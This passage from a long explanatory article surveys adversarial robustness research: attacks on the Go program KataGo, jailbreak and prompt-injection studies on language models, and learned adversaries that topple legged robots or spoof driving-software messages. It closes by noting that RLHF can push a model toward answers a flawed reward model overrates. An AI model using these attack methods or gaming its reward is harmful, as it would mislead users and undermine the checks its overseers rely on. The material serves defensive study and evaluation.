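The nine rounds also made the defender harder to beat when it searched more deeply. The new attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computing to learn to beat the defender at 1,024 visits as at 256. After 1,401 GPU-days, its training had stalled and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another new attacker also failed when the defender searched deeply. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at high visit counts.

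The protection was much weaker when the defender searched less. At 256 visits, the new attacker was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

The ninth-round attacker used 26% as much computing as its victim's total training, compared with 14% for the original attack on KataGo, and won less often. Attacking had become harder, but the attacker still needed much less computing than the defender. These defences could help a good deal against a known opponent, but an operator would still lose many games to opponents able to query the finished program and train against it.

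### Possible routes to a stronger defence

Tseng and colleagues think training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Finding attacks used most of the computing in their experiment, so they suggest looking for methods that need less. One is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations instead of searching for a real game that would produce the same failure. These disturbances take less computing to find, but some may not correspond to any possible game.

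*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another candidate, a method called MADRID. It searches for a varied collection of situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. This could suit seeded training, which needs difficult positions but not an attacker able to reach them. But finding a position that KataGo misjudges is easier than leading KataGo into it during a game, so the collection might include many positions that matter little in practice.

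A network that learned more from each attack would need to train on fewer of them. No method tested so far has achieved this for rings. The seeded network and the nine-round defender both trained on many old variants and still failed against new ones.

Other methods replace ordinary self-play. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds a population of policies by training each new one to beat a mixture of the existing ones, much as fictitious play responds to an average of past strategies. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, is designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might automatically discover ring attacks and train agents to resist them.

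DeepNash shows that equilibrium methods can work in a very large game, since Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. But its strong play doesn't establish that a similar Go program would resist a specially trained attacker, because KataGo was also very strong against ordinary opponents. Population methods also depend on an agent in the population finding the trap. Finding even one ring attack took a lot of computing, so finding many this way could take a very large amount.

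A defender could also keep learning while an attacker trains against it. All the attacks described here relied on a frozen victim, so continued learning would remove one of the attacker's main advantages. It would help less against an attacker who had already trained in private with a copy of the program.

### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combinations of a large ring and other features can still make the network fail.

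The networks have changed considerably since then. In August 2026, KataGo's developers announced on its training site that the main run was switching its self-play to transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. A transformer is now the highest-rated network on the site. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

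Nobody appears to have published a test of these transformers, or of KataGo's 2025 networks, against an attacker trained to beat them. The site's ratings don't measure how well they would resist one, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and nothing in particular leads those networks to build the rings that an attacker would.

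## Does greater capability make an agent robust by default?

KataGo became far stronger than any human player without learning to protect a large ring of stones, so great skill at a task doesn't guarantee robustness. That still leaves room for weaker claims. People who expect capable agents to become robust by default, without training aimed at resisting attacks, may mean any of these:

- A more capable agent fails less often against an attacker with a fixed budget.
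- A more capable agent costs more to break.
- A sufficiently capable agent has no cheap exploits left.

### What would count as evidence

Whether a more capable agent seems harder to break can depend on how testers measure the attacker's budget. Suppose an attack takes 100 tries to fool either of two language models, one ten times as large as the other. Each try means running the model, which takes about ten times as much computing for the large one. An attacker limited to 100 tries does equally well against both, but needs about ten times as much computing to break the large one. Comparing the attack's computing with the victim's training can reverse the result. If the developers also used ten times as much data for the large model, training it took about 100 times as much computing, so breaking it takes only about a tenth as much computing relative to its training.

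To test whether more capable agents fail less often, researchers would need agents that differ only in capability. They would train a new attacker against each with the same budget and compare the success rates. To test whether more capable agents are harder to break, they would measure how much computing an attacker needs to reach a set success rate, such as 50%. Both tests need new attackers because several Go defences stopped the original attacker but failed against new ones.

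Nobody can fully confirm that an agent has no low-effort exploits, because there may be some that no one has found. Finding one would refute the claim, provided that people agree on what counts as low effort.

The Go results refute only this claim about exploits that require few resources. Wang and colleagues used about 14% as much computation to find the ring attack as was used to train KataGo, which is a lot. But once they had found it, Kellin Pelrine could win with it unaided, so each further win required almost no additional resources.

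The same results are compatible with the other two claims. More search cut the original attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%, so KataGo failed a little less often as it got stronger. The Go experiments provide little evidence about how the effort needed to find a new exploit grows with strength, because the researchers didn't train separate attackers against a range of undefended programs.

### The case for and against robustness by default

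One reason to expect robustness is that larger training sets leave fewer situations unfamiliar. Image recognition research gives this some support, as several studies found that more training data and larger networks made classifiers harder to fool.

More computation at run time may also help, because an agent that checks its first choice of action can catch a mistake before acting on it. Unlike adversarial training, extra computation doesn't require developers to guess what attackers will do.

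Finally, a general agent's training covers more than its task. KataGo was trained only on Go, so it can't recognise that an opponent is behaving like a swindler. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about fraud, and might treat a web page that asks for a password as suspicious.

One argument against this is that training usually reduces a network's average error, and rare situations contribute little to that average. Suppose a program always loses from a type of position that comes up in one game in a thousand. Learning to handle that position perfectly would raise its win rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so a change that gains 0.2 points in ordinary games would help twice as much. But an attacker who can steer every game into that position can beat the program nearly every time.

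A larger training set would contain more examples of that position, but the attacker can look for a rarer one. Among KataGo's 57 million training games, a one-in-a-million position would appear about 57 times. With ten times as many games, it would appear about 570 times, but a one-in-ten-million position would still appear only about 57 times. There will always be rarer positions, so robustness depends on how well the network generalises from the positions it has seen.

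The disagreement is mainly about what broad training teaches an agent. If it teaches principles that also hold in strange situations, it won't matter much how rare a situation is. If it mostly teaches rules that work in common situations, attackers will keep finding cases where those rules fail.

### A dispute over the ring attack

Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go attack, said in an online discussion that the work made him expect less robustness from scale. He had thought it very likely that KataGo had weaknesses, but was unsure how hard they would be to find, because tree search would in theory correct any mistake given unlimited time, and more training data had made image classifiers more robust. When he began, about half of the people who commented on the project told him he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half said weaknesses obviously existed and weren't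 worth demonstrating.

The team nearly missed the ring attack. After patching the passing exploit, they considered cancelling the next training run but let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the attacker's win rate suddenly rose. If they had stopped the run, KataGo might have looked robust only because the search for an attack was too short.

A commenter called the exploit "a curiosity at best" and expected new training to remove it, since its cause was probably already known. A second commenter replied that fixing one weakness is little evidence of how many remain, especially in Go, where few people have a reason to look for more. The second commenter doubted that the first would bet at 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of searching would find no other weakness, and said that people who expect training to remove such failures should make predictions that others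 can test, preferably in less time than that.

The reply has held up better so far. Training on ring positions didn't stop new ring attacks, and an attacker found the unrelated gift attack. But the commenter was partly right about rings, because KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old positions correctly. A fair test would be to train a new attacker against KataGo's current transformers, with at least as much compute as the original attack used. If the commenter is right, that attacker should win very few games.

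### Is Go a special case?

The evidence for a general problem would be stronger if other strong game agents had similar weaknesses, because rings of stones exist only in Go and the programs known to misjudge them share much of their design. One participant in the same discussion reported finding a way in 2018 to exploit an AlphaZero program at connect four, though connect four is a very small game.

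*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* tested TiZero, a leading agent for a football video game, using MADRID, its method for collecting situations that an agent handles badly. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's position. It repeatedly alters the starting situations and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference policy. It found varied weaknesses, including one involving the offside rule.

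MADRID sets up each situation directly, however, so these results don't show that an opponent could steer TiZero into one during a match.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) uses chess to test more directly whether extra training data removes rare failures. Balogh and Jelasity trained small language-model-style networks on lists of chess moves, and the networks had to learn the rules from those lists alone. An opponent then played legal moves as White, and the network failed if it ever replied with an illegal move.

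The table shows how often networks trained on random legal games failed. In the first row, White plays the legal move that the network assigns the highest probability, which is close to ordinary play.

| How White chooses its moves | 500,000 training games | 2 million | 10 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most likely, according to the network | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| At random | 95% | 85% | 67% |
| Least likely, according to the network | 95% | 84% | 52% |
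| To make an illegal reply as probable as possible | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

The network trained on 20 times as many games failed less than half as often in ordinary play, but the strongest attack still worked nearly every time. That attack needs no training, only the network's predictions after each legal move. This result is consistent with the view that greater capability does not make an agent robust by default.

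Also training the network to keep track of the pieces made little difference. A network trained this way on ten million games failed 19% of the time in ordinary play and 98% of the time under the strongest attack.

These networks were small and not especially good at chess. A normal chess engine has the rules built in, so it can't make an illegal move. The experiment is evidence about how networks learn rules from examples, but it doesn't show that the best chess engines have a weakness like KataGo's. Other networks in the study did considerably better with different data or training, but all 24 made illegal moves.

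### Do larger language models resist attacks better?

Language models make it easier to isolate the effect of scale, because developers often release one design in many sizes. The main attacks on them are jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which insert an attacker's instructions into the text that a model processes.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked two families of models, Pythia (about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) and Qwen2.5 (500 million to 14 billion). They first trained the models to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email, without any safety training. The attacks added a short string to a text to make the model misclassify it.

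Larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked better against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, model size made no difference.

Model size is an imperfect measure of capability here. The smallest Pythia model identified spam with 98% accuracy and the largest with 99%, so the larger model was hardly better. But the gap on film reviews was also fairly small (86% against 95.5%), and robustness improved dramatically there.

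The evidence that larger models take more compute to break is stronger. Each attempt requires running the victim model, so larger models always took more compute to attack. Larger Pythia models also took more attempts. Qwen2.5 models needed a similar number of attempts at every size, so most of the extra compute went to running a bigger model.

The attacks still took little computation compared with training. Against Pythia models sorting spam, an attack using a millionth of the victim's original training computation succeeded about half the time. A small amount of adversarial training cut its success rate to less than 10%. This attack has to start again for each new text, whereas the ring attack can win game after game, so the amounts of computation aren't directly comparable.

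Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. On a graph of the attacker's computing against the defender's, with logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computing would force the attacker to use only twice as much. So attackers had the advantage when both sides increased their computing by the same factor.

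The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, although each example took more computing to process. They were also better at resisting the attack when it was moved from the end of a text to just before the end. When it was moved to the beginning, none of the models resisted it reliably. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computing than attack if the trend continues, but this extrapolates well beyond the model sizes they tested. It also assumes adversarial training, so the models wouldn't be robust by default.

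Safety training complicates most comparisons between language models. Howe and colleagues tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 models and found that the larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests. They attribute this to larger models learning more from the safety training. Larger commercial models may therefore be safer, but the improvement would depend on developers continuing to train for safety.

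### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and developers can let them work for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust, without training either model to resist the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with almost anything. In another, it had to answer a question from a website that contained hostile instructions.

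In many of these tests, attack success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. This is probably the best evidence for robustness by default, because the extra reasoning also improved ordinary performance and wasn't tailored to any attack. By contrast, Zaremba and colleagues say that making models larger had done little to make them robust, and cite another study in which models trained with more compute did worse on jailbreak tests.

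A little extra reasoning sometimes made attacks more successful, though further reasoning made them less successful. Some attacks work only if the model is capable enough to follow the attacker's instructions.

The benefit also depended on having a clear rule, because reasoning can't settle what an unclear rule means. When the model had to decide whether a request was harmful, attackers could often find an ambiguous wording, and longer reasoning didn't stop them. Even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer to such a request broke the rules.

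Altered images were another exception. Images designed to fool a different model misled a version of o1 46% of the time, and the most reasoning tested lowered this only to 39%, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They argue that reasoning helps only if the model can interpret the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions. A model that misperceives an image may base its reasoning on that mistake.

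McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. From least to most robust, the models averaged 1%, 20% and 62% on a set of image tasks under attack. The researchers then told each model to ignore any text in the picture, while an attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat a hostile message. The instruction made the attack much harder against the most robust model and made little difference to the middle one. The attack on the least robust model failed without the instruction but succeeded with it.

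A larger, 20-billion-parameter reasoning model also gained little robustness from thinking longer until researchers trained its image-processing network to resist attacks. So reasoning seems to increase the robustness a model already has, which for images came from adversarial training.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, if the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

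Longer reasoning can make a model perform worse even when there is no attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to produce this effect in models including Claude Opus 4 and o3. Longer reasoning mostly didn't hurt performance on tasks where larger models do worse. A larger model and a model that reasons longer can therefore have different weaknesses, even if both score higher on ordinary tests.

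### Have newer models become harder to attack?

Companies now report how often prompt injection succeeds against their models, and the rates have fallen quickly. The decline is clearest in Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5.5, reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

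The true success rate may be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If each scenario were one independent try, an attack that worked 1% of the time would fail in all 129 about 27% of the time. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in its own software, so the result may not hold for other companies' products.

An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

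Those figures also show why the number of attempts matters. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It took 200, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Persistent attackers can therefore succeed often even when single attempts rarely do, but treating attempts as independent would overstate the danger.

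*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's defense scores as 99.99% for attacks that address the model directly and 97.13% for attacks hidden in outside material such as web pages. Agents have to read outside material to do most useful work, so the lower score matters more for them.

Some attacks still work on the newest models. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long workplace tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. In *FrontierBreach*, it reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but even one genuine success shows that a model can still fail.

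Resistance to one threat also doesn't guarantee resistance to others. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos 5 set a record on Gray Swan's injection test but was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall resistance to attack.

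Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported that in 2024 Gleave saw little prospect of fixing jailbreaks soon if researchers couldn't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go. The newer figures suggest he was too pessimistic about how far attack rates could fall, but they fit his prediction that such weaknesses would be hard to eliminate.

They provide much weaker evidence that capability was the cause. Newer models are more capable, but companies have also worked hard to make them resist these particular attacks. To separate the two effects, a company would have to publish results for successive models trained without that work.

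More defensive training doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

### How robust are people?

People have exploitable weaknesses too. Two lines of equal length look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, even to someone who has just measured them. Phishing emails exploit people's judgement much as prompt injection exploits an agent, by placing a harmful instruction in what looks like an ordinary message.

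It is hard to say whether people would do better than agents in the same tests. The attacker that learned to beat KataGo played about a million games against copies of it that did not learn from their losses. Nobody can do this to a person, but if someone could play a million games against a Go champion and reset the champion's memory after each one, they might well find a strange strategy that beat the champion.

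In practice, however, an attacker doesn't get that opportunity against a human player. A professional who loses a ring of stones will watch for rings in the next game, and other professionals will hear about it. A frozen program repeats its mistake, as does every copy, so Pelrine could keep winning with the same plan. Even if people have just as many weaknesses, each one is harder to find and stops working sooner.

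No person or agent could meet a standard of robustness that allowed no failures. Average performance is too lenient a standard, because KataGo meets it easily and still loses to adversarial attacks. David Wu, KataGo's developer, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases, and Gleave's team has started calling them "typically superhuman".

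A more useful standard is that an agent shouldn't make serious mistakes that a competent person would avoid in the same situation. KataGo fails this standard when it lets its ring of stones be captured. A driving agent doesn't fail it when an attacker deletes a pedestrian from its only camera image, because a person who saw only that image would miss the pedestrian too.

Some image models have moved towards this standard. McDonald and colleagues asked models for the shape of a football in a picture, while an attacker altered the picture to make them answer "cube". The least robust model gave that answer when the change looked like faint noise and the ball was still round. The attacker had to make the ball look like a cube to fool the most robust model, and a person might then have given the same answer.

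The comparison with people works less well where people disagree about the right answer, as they do about some harmful requests, or where no person can do the task. It also leaves out scale. A company may run thousands of copies of an agent, so an exploit that works on one can cause far more harm than a trick that works on one employee. Matching a person's robustness may therefore not be enough for such an agent, and the cost of finding an exploit has to be high compared with what an attacker could gain by using it on every copy.

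## Who or what would find such inputs outside the laboratory?

Researchers found most of the harmful inputs described so far by running an optimiser against a copy of the agent, sometimes for millions of steps. Outside the laboratory, an intruder might search for them deliberately. They could also turn up without anyone intending harm. A robot that works long enough in bad conditions might encounter one by chance, and training may lead a system to find another network's errors if its reward depends on that network's output.

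### What an intruder would need

An attacker who stays within a perturbation bound needs an original input to alter, a way to show the agent the altered version, and a reason to keep the change small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that real attackers often have such a reason. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found none.

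Their main example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, instead of altering it very slightly as in the usual story. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

Other popular examples have the same problem. A driver can defeat a number-plate camera with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, and the spray works even if a person checks the picture. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or refilm a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers and malware authors do attack machine-learning systems, but they build their inputs from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

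A defence against small changes may do nothing against people who make larger ones. One classifier of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to fool it with changes below a set size. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of each picture, leaving the digit easy to read, and the classifier failed every time. They also drew a line across the picture at random, and half the time this fooled the classifier within six attempts.

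Attacking an agent while it runs is harder than altering a single picture. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) describes several obstacles. At 60 frames a second, an attacker has about 17 milliseconds to work out each change, and some attacks take longer. Others try several versions of a frame and reset the environment in between, which an attacker can't do with a car on the road. A Pong agent also bases each decision on the four most recent frames, and by the time the attacker sees the newest, the agent has already stored the other three unaltered.

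Their own attack avoids these obstacles by preparing a single change in advance. The attacker records one episode, copies the victim's network, and keeps the moments when the choice of action matters most. An algorithm then searches for one pattern that changes the agent's action at most of those moments. Adding the pattern to a new observation takes about 0.03 milliseconds. In three Atari games, the attack cut returns by up to 100%, even with an l-infinity bound of 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that bound is about two and a half 8-bit steps, so rounding wouldn't erase the pattern.

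A real-time attack is therefore feasible, but this one requires access to the victim's weights and control of its sensor data. Tekgul and Marchal assume the attacker can read the agent's memory but not change it. They point out that an attacker who could rewrite the memory would not need a carefully calculated perturbation.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. One of its programming interfaces did not check who was connecting, so an attacker on an adjacent network could install code on the robot. An attacker who can install code has little reason to attack the robot by shifting an orientation reading by two degrees.

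### What attackers do with full access

In simulated tests, Benaharon and colleagues gave AI coding agents access to the messages that pass between the parts of a robot's software, and had some agents write attacks while another wrote defences. The first target was Autoware, a driving package, on an empty 60-metre road. The attacking programs sent false reports of obstacles, set the speed limit to zero, sent false messages that the car had already arrived, and issued competing steering commands. The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6.

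Few of these attacks depend much on the agent being a neural network. For example, a speed limit of zero would stop any car that obeyed it, including one with a hand-written controller.

Small changes became useful to the attacker once the defender started to reject large ones. In the second simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to walk three metres. The defending program rejected tilt readings above a limit, so the attacker fed in a false tilt that grew gradually. The early values passed the filter, and the robot fell. When the defender lowered the limit from about 20 degrees to 13, the robot finished two walks out of three. A later attack kept its false turning rate just below the defender's threshold.

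A bound on the size of a change therefore describes a realistic attacker in at least one setting, where the attacker has to get past a plausibility check. Across the whole humanoid study, the attacks that stopped an undefended robot still stopped it in 79 of 90 trials with a defence running. But the study covers one run of eight rounds on one short walk, which is too little to show how well such defences work in general.

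### What remains of the threat

Much of the remaining threat comes from attackers who buy the same robot or train a similar policy, because they can search for harmful inputs in private for as long as they like. Huang and colleagues showed that input changes calculated on one policy often harm another, and the pattern that Tekgul and Marchal prepare in advance needs almost no computing during the attack.

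Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with the others partly for this reason. They argue that a classifier that gets more of its possible inputs wrong should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and occur across different models. The fast gradient sign method produces a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs, yet those inputs nearly always fool an undefended network.

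An attacker can also use physical objects, without touching the agent's software. Putting stickers on a sign takes more effort and expertise than covering it with a bag, and the main advantage is that stickers may look harmless. Objects can also mislead an agent by accident. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling T-shirts printed with speed-limit signs.

An input that defeats a driving policy may work on every vehicle that runs the same weights, whereas knocking down a stop sign affects only one junction. A laborious search for such an input can therefore be worthwhile. Similarly, once Kellin Pelrine had learned the ring attack, he could keep using it to beat Go programs.

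Whether a defence is worth having depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose it lowers ordinary accuracy by c and raises accuracy under attack by g. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the defence helps overall when

p > c / (c + g).

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 5 percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by 60 is worth having if more than 7.7% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which this threshold was 7.1% for one defended model. The calculation treats every error as equally bad, which would be wrong if attackers chose the moments when an error does the most damage.

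For a robot in a locked building, that share may be close to zero. An AI agent that reads the web is far more exposed, because a prompt injection can sit on any public page and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

### Toppling a four-legged robot

An agent's working environment has no aim, so it doesn't search for harmful inputs. But a robot outdoors faces sensor errors, shoves and awkward commands all day. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether disturbances of an ordinary size can combine to make a robot that otherwise performs well fall.

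The target was a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Team CERBERUS had used the controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where robots explore tunnels and caves, and it rarely failed in the real world. Its network receives 341 numbers, including joint positions, recent movements and 208 measurements of the height of the ground.

Shi and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to make the robot fall. They limited the changes it could make, based on experience of running robots in the field.

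| What the adversary altered | Limit | Largest change per step (0.02 seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Orientation error (roll, pitch and yaw) | ±3° | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

A force of 15 newtons is about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. The orientation limit is based on motion-capture measurements, which showed that the robot's estimate of its own orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees when it walked on a flat indoor floor. These errors grow on rough or slippery ground.

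The adversary learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the aim of maximising

E[Σₜ γᵗ(−alive + r_aux)] − λ Πᵢ ‖θᵢ‖∞.

The term "alive" is 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary does best by toppling it quickly. The extra reward r_aux credits the adversary for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors, so it has something to learn from before its first success. The last term penalises the product of the sizes of the adversary's layers of weights, θᵢ, which discourages sudden changes in its output. Without this penalty, the adversary's output flipped back and forth between its limits, which real orientation errors rarely do.

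Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding the adversary whenever the controller's reward fell. The adversary then made the robot walk badly but never toppled it. The controller received zero reward for a fall and penalties for walking badly, so the adversary gained more by keeping the robot upright. Many earlier observation attacks use this kind of reversed reward, and a tester who relied on it here would have missed the falls.

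With the better reward, the adversary succeeded when it could alter at least two of the commands, the orientation and the forces, but failed when it could alter only one. A team that tested each kind of disturbance separately would have passed this controller.

The damage came from the timing of the adversary's changes. In simulation, an adversary that could see the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then made it fall. The adversary altered only a few quantities, so the damage can't have come from thousands of tiny changes adding up, as it does with pictures.

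### Random tests, people and a learned adversary

Shi and colleagues compared their adversary with random testing on a simpler controller that cannot see the terrain. The simulated robot walked forward on flat ground while each method pushed its body with up to 100 newtons in each direction. The four standard tests included constant pushes, short impacts and maximum-strength pushes that changed direction every two seconds. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary caused one every time.

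If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate under that test is probably below 0.3%. The random tests were therefore quite informative about random pushes, but they gave no information about pushes chosen according to how the robot is standing.

People did a little better than chance. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the same simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled pushes and some of its movement commands. Three succeeded, with attacks that took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary that Shi and colleagues had slowed to roughly human speed and withheld the joint readings from. One vandal probably wouldn't find the weakness quickly, but a 3% success rate after five minutes suggests that a determined group would.

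A controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons could withstand larger forces than one trained without them, but a learned adversary still toppled it.

Controllers that don't use neural networks can have this weakness too. Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary against a model predictive controller, which plans each movement from equations for the robot's body. The adversary made a simulated Unitree A1 fall while staying within the same limits on commands and orientation errors. This suggests that some of the fragility comes from balancing on legs, regardless of the type of controller.

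### What happened on the real robot

On the real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues altered only the commands and the orientation readings, because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. They worked on flat ground for safety and stopped each successful attack just before the robot hit the floor. Both the real and the simulated robot lost their balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees.

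That agreement is important because many attacks on simulated robots have never been tested on a real one. It also puts the point of failure between 2 and 3 degrees, a range the robot's natural errors sometimes reach.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal use is not negligible. The experiment supports this only in part, because it shows that each disturbance can be of a normal size but not that the whole sequence is likely. The adversary chose its next move 50 times a second based on how the robot was standing, which no operator or gust of wind does. Nobody has measured how often such a sequence occurs by chance when a robot is in use.

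These combinations may happen more often than a simple calculation suggests, partly because disturbances tend to occur together. If large orientation errors and hard knocks to the feet each occurred 1% of the time and were independent, they would coincide 0.01% of the time. But slipping and being pushed also make the orientation estimate worse, so the true figure could be much closer to 1%. The operator may then react with a sudden new command, adding the third kind of disturbance.

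### Repair and renewed attack

Shi and colleagues then used the adversary to improve the controller. During further training, the robot faced the adversary 5% of the time and random disturbances otherwise. More exposure to the adversary can make a controller so cautious that it keeps its balance by barely performing its task. The retrained controller followed speed commands about as well as before, with average tracking errors changing by less than 0.01 metres per second.

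A new adversary could not topple the repaired robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot withstood the same attack while the operator also pushed it. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly fallen out of balance with the original controller. In this case, training against an attacker seems to have helped with ordinary bad conditions, probably because the adversary's disturbances resembled them. But these were demonstrations, and Shi and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran.

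The repair didn't always work so well. In one experiment with the simpler controller, the first adversary could push the robot to only one side. After the controller learned to resist those pushes, a new adversary without that restriction toppled it, mostly by pushing to the other side. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues first trained a simple controller with random pushes only from roughly in front and behind. One round of attack and repair made it more resistant to pushes towards one side, and a second round improved its resistance on both. The researchers had left these gaps in the training on purpose, but the results resemble, on a small scale, what happened to the Go defenders.

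The failed attack on the repaired ANYmal is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. Shi and colleagues concede that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness, and each training run tends to settle on a single strategy.

*Keep on Going* (2025) applies similar methods to humanoids, training an attacker that alters both what the robot observes and what its motors do. The paper concentrates the attacks on moments when the robot is vulnerable, because an attacker that interferes constantly wastes much of its effort on stable postures. The robot can also learn to recognise constant interference and respond by moving cautiously, which hides its weaknesses instead of removing them.

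Coding agents have gone through the same cycle with driving software. In the study by Benaharon and colleagues, all five attacks in the second round left the car stuck. The defender responded with a program that sent commands straight to the steering, brakes and throttle, and in the third round the car reached its goal every time. That program switched itself off when it detected another program sending the same kind of command. In the fourth round, an attacker deliberately sent such commands, which switched off the defence, and the car crashed.

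### Learned controllers at work

Most of the policies that researchers attack play Atari games or control simulated walkers, and nobody depends on them. The ANYmal controller is a clear exception, since it had already controlled a robot underground in a competition. AI agents based on language models are also widely used, and prompt injections against them are probably the most practical of all the attacks considered here.

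None of these studies traces a real accident to a small or unlucky change in a learned controller's input, which is weak evidence that such accidents are rare. Shi and colleagues could measure the error in the robot's orientation estimate only because cameras recorded its true position. A robot in a mine has no such cameras. If it fell after a 3-degree error, its log would contain the wrong reading with no sign of the error, so investigators would probably blame the slippery ground.

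Ordinary faults can also do harm without any rare sequence. A dirty lens might harm a robot much as strong blur harmed π₀.₅ in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and the effect would last until somebody cleaned the lens.

### When another network does the searching

Many AI systems learn from a reward that another network calculates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then trains to get high predicted ratings. If the reward model gives some bad answers a high score, training will push the first model towards those answers.

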